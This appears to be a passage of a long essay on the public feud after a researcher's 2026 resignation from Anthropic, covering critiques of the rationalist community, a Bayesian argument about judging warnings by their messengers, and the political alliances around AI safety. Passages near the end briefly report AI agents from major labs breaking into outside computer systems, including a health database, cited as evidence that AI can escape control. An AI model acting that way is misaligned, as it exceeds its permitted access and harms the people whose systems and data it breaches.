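The feud followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced in seven posts on 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2026) quoted his claims that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives soften in public what they say privately.

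The first post drew more than a hundred million views within about a day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the count at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for safety researcher Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

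Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing. It attributed the reaction to Coxon to his reach and a change in the political climate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

The first attack on Coxon's motives came from the right. Parker Thayer, a researcher, noticed that accounts belonging to well-known "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's posts within minutes of their publication. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports Thayer's theory that this was a sophisticated publicity operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer pointed out that two major funders of AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also investors in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who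 owns a competing AI company, agreed that it was a "psy op".

The investments are a real conflict of interest, since expensive rules could protect established companies from new competitors. The rest of the theory is weak. People who have worried about AI for years will repost a warning about it without anyone organizing them. Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, and he told Axios that he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports. He did become famous, but accusing his former employer of recklessness was an unlikely way to help it go public.

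### What the commentators held against the rationalists

Most news reports began with the warning. Kaitlyn Huamani, covering the resignation for the Associated Press, connected it to existing fears inside and outside the industry that AI could escape human control. The rationalist connection came up in profiles. The Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist scene, which caught the attention of Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo.

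Of the critics who then wrote about the community, Duncan emphasized race science and neoreaction the most. The opening summary of his long essay names both, along with "salvation stories" and "abusive experiments". He argues that to judge the warning "we need to understand the people who are making it". The Huxiu version's section on Yarvin describes his openly racist writing and his praise for white-nationalist publications, and suggests that his plan for rule by the able appealed to rationalists who expected to be among the rulers. The obvious objection to this emphasis is that reactionaries were a tiny minority in the reader surveys.

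Duncan's conclusion is more careful than his summary. In the Huxiu version, he allows that Coxon may be sincere. He objects that the people who assess AI and the people who build it belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules about conflicts of interest. He wants compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision, which would be good rules whether or not anyone in the circle had read Yarvin.

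Marshall objected to the ideas themselves. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said it gave him pause that so many of the people predicting doom believed in them. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

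Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores the danger of drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays young enthusiasts to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The enthusiasts live with the drone companies' employees and go to the same parties. When the companies propose to regulate themselves as a cartel, the enthusiasts are to supervise it. Greenwood criticizes insularity, neglect of ordinary harms and regulatory capture, and race plays no part in the comparison. The satire depends on the danger being silly, though, because the same enthusiasts would look far-sighted if dogs were visibly growing thumbs.

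Gyges, under the name segyges, had written the hostile line-by-line commentary on Alexander's private email about race and IQ, but led the October essay with sex. In it, Gyges calls the community around Yudkowsky a "sex cult", describes everyone else in AI safety as a smokescreen for it, and concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy". Gyges also quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who used the same insult about Yudkowsky's circle and then called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers, whose statements he took "quite seriously". Gyges considers this pair of opinions very common. If so, many people in the industry already judge the community separately from its arguments.

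Other critics objected to the community's religious traits or its funding. In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) compares the community to a church, with scriptures, ceremonies and weak accountability. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of giving more and more money to one another. It mentions that Manifund, one of the organizers of Manifest, had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of FTX.

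The podcast *The AI Doom Sex Cult* (Dreaming Against The Machine, 2026) made the clearest use of the community's past to discredit its warning about AI. It promised to explain where the story of AI doom comes from "and why you shouldn't take it seriously". *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) had criticized the community's cults but called its thinking about AI safety good. Quillette, which had defended Manifest's choice of guests against the Guardian, also published *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), in which Kaplan, a computer scientist, disputed the prediction of doom directly and discussed what recent incidents with rogue AI agents did and did not show.

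### When the messenger matters

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the speaker matters only where listeners can't check the argument themselves. Outsiders can check parts of Coxon's warning by reading the reports of AI agents breaking into real computer systems and following the reasoning about why a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. But they can't check Hubinger's figure of more than one in ten, which rests on his judgment, or what executives say in private.

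For those parts, what matters is how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
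|---|---|---|---|
| A careful researcher | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| Someone who would almost always predict doom | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Two careful researchers who judge independently | 90% each | 30% each | 32% |
| A careful researcher and a friend who repeats the warning | 90% for the first | 30% for the first | 14% |

The second row shows the most damage that a reputation for false alarms can normally do. The warning becomes worthless as evidence, and the listener's estimate of the danger stays at 5%. The warning could lower that estimate only if the speaker were more likely to give it when it was false than when it was true. So even completely discrediting the rationalists' character would not be a reason to think AI is safe, and Marshall refused to make that inference.

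The last two rows support Duncan's best point, which is that if forty people learned to fear AI from the same essays and one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of forty strangers. But the warning also has supporters from outside the community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction, and neither entered the field through LessWrong.

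The history of race and IQ could matter in a similar way. Some rationalists gave hereditarianism more credit than the evidence supported, so a reader might suspect them of overrating other startling conclusions and discount their estimates somewhat. But this is evidence about the people who made that mistake, and nobody in this dispute produced hereditarian statements by Coxon or Hubinger. The community's record of predictions about AI also tests its judgment about AI much more directly than its record on genetics does.

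Associations matter more when someone asks for power. A person can be right about a danger and still be a bad choice to manage it. An official who decides which harms from AI count, and to whom, makes many choices that the public will never see. Voters may reasonably ask whether that official believes some races are less intelligent, who pays the official and who the official's friends are. Gyges and Greenwood both make this case in their titles and conclusions, where they object to letting these people make or enforce rules. That objection is much stronger than the case against believing these people's warnings.

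### How supporters replied

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, answered the administration in October. He wrote that the movement had warned for a decade that AI might not follow human wishes, and that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently shown this by breaking into outside systems, including an Australian health database. He also contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with charities that effective altruists support and that expect to save more than 340,000 lives.

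The break-ins confirm the part of the warning about control, whatever one thinks of the people who gave it. They are weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, and Singer said he was not a doomer. He did not discuss race science or neoreaction because the administration had not accused effective altruists of either.

Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera, a former diplomat, pointed to its funding for malaria nets and new housing, and said that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. Defenders of LessWrong made the same argument about neoreactionaries in 2013. Both were right about the numbers, but the earlier argument did little to change what outsiders remembered.

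### Allies and elections

Senator Bernie Sanders's involvement suggests that this history did not make AI safety untouchable on the left. On 4 March 2026 Sanders, the country's best-known democratic socialist, posted a video of his visit to Silicon Valley, where he had asked "leading AI experts", including Yudkowsky, whether humanity was in danger. Gyges says that Yudkowsky advises Sanders on AI policy. The video alone is thin evidence for that, but it shows that Sanders did not mind the public seeing them together. By September he was proposing to ban superintelligence, the position closest to Yudkowsky's own. He may not have known about Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias, or he may have known and thought them irrelevant.

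The movement had also found allies on the right. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that labour unions and a conservative think tank had joined AI safety groups in endorsing principles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Many of these allies did not share the movement's most extreme fears. FLI was also paying for videos about AI, some of which left out extinction and showed existing systems behaving unexpectedly. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, went on Tucker Carlson's show, and Megyn Kelly's website presented Coxon's case in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence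 Could Wipe* (2026).

These alliances formed around shared demands, so allies could have their own reasons and did not have to endorse LessWrong. A union may want to protect jobs, for example, and a religious conservative may object to machines that imitate people. The same kind of alliance was open to AI ethics researchers, many of whom also want AI companies to be accountable. This is another sign that their quarrel with AI safety was about more than its members' past.

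After Coxon resigned, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Ough reports that most were Democrats. In the administration, however, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and Trump called the danger a hoax, according to Shalev (2026) in *Three AI’s Reveal Why AI Could End Humanity and Whose to Blame*. AI safety's reputation on the right therefore suffered from its association with Democratic donors and lawmakers, while critics on the left were still explaining its connections to Thiel and Yarvin.

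The November midterms were a rough test of whether any of this lost anyone votes. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The AI industry had also campaigned. Its best-known group, Leading the Future, received money from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Obsolete, a newsletter, quotes OpenAI staff who were anxious to separate the company from the group.

Democrats had made most of the calls for action after Coxon's resignation, and their association with AI safety clearly did not make them lose the election. That doesn't show that voters approved of the movement, because Trump was very unpopular, with a net approval that Singer had put at minus 26 points in October. Greenwood lists jobs, data centres, scams and violence inspired by AI among Americans' growing worries about the technology. These worries are closer to Gebru's concerns than to fears of extinction.

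In a newsletter published after the election, Torres announced plans for an institute to oppose the TESCREAL movements. Torres hoped to find an audience among the young progressives entering the House and Senate in January 2027, many of whom will also hear from Sanders.
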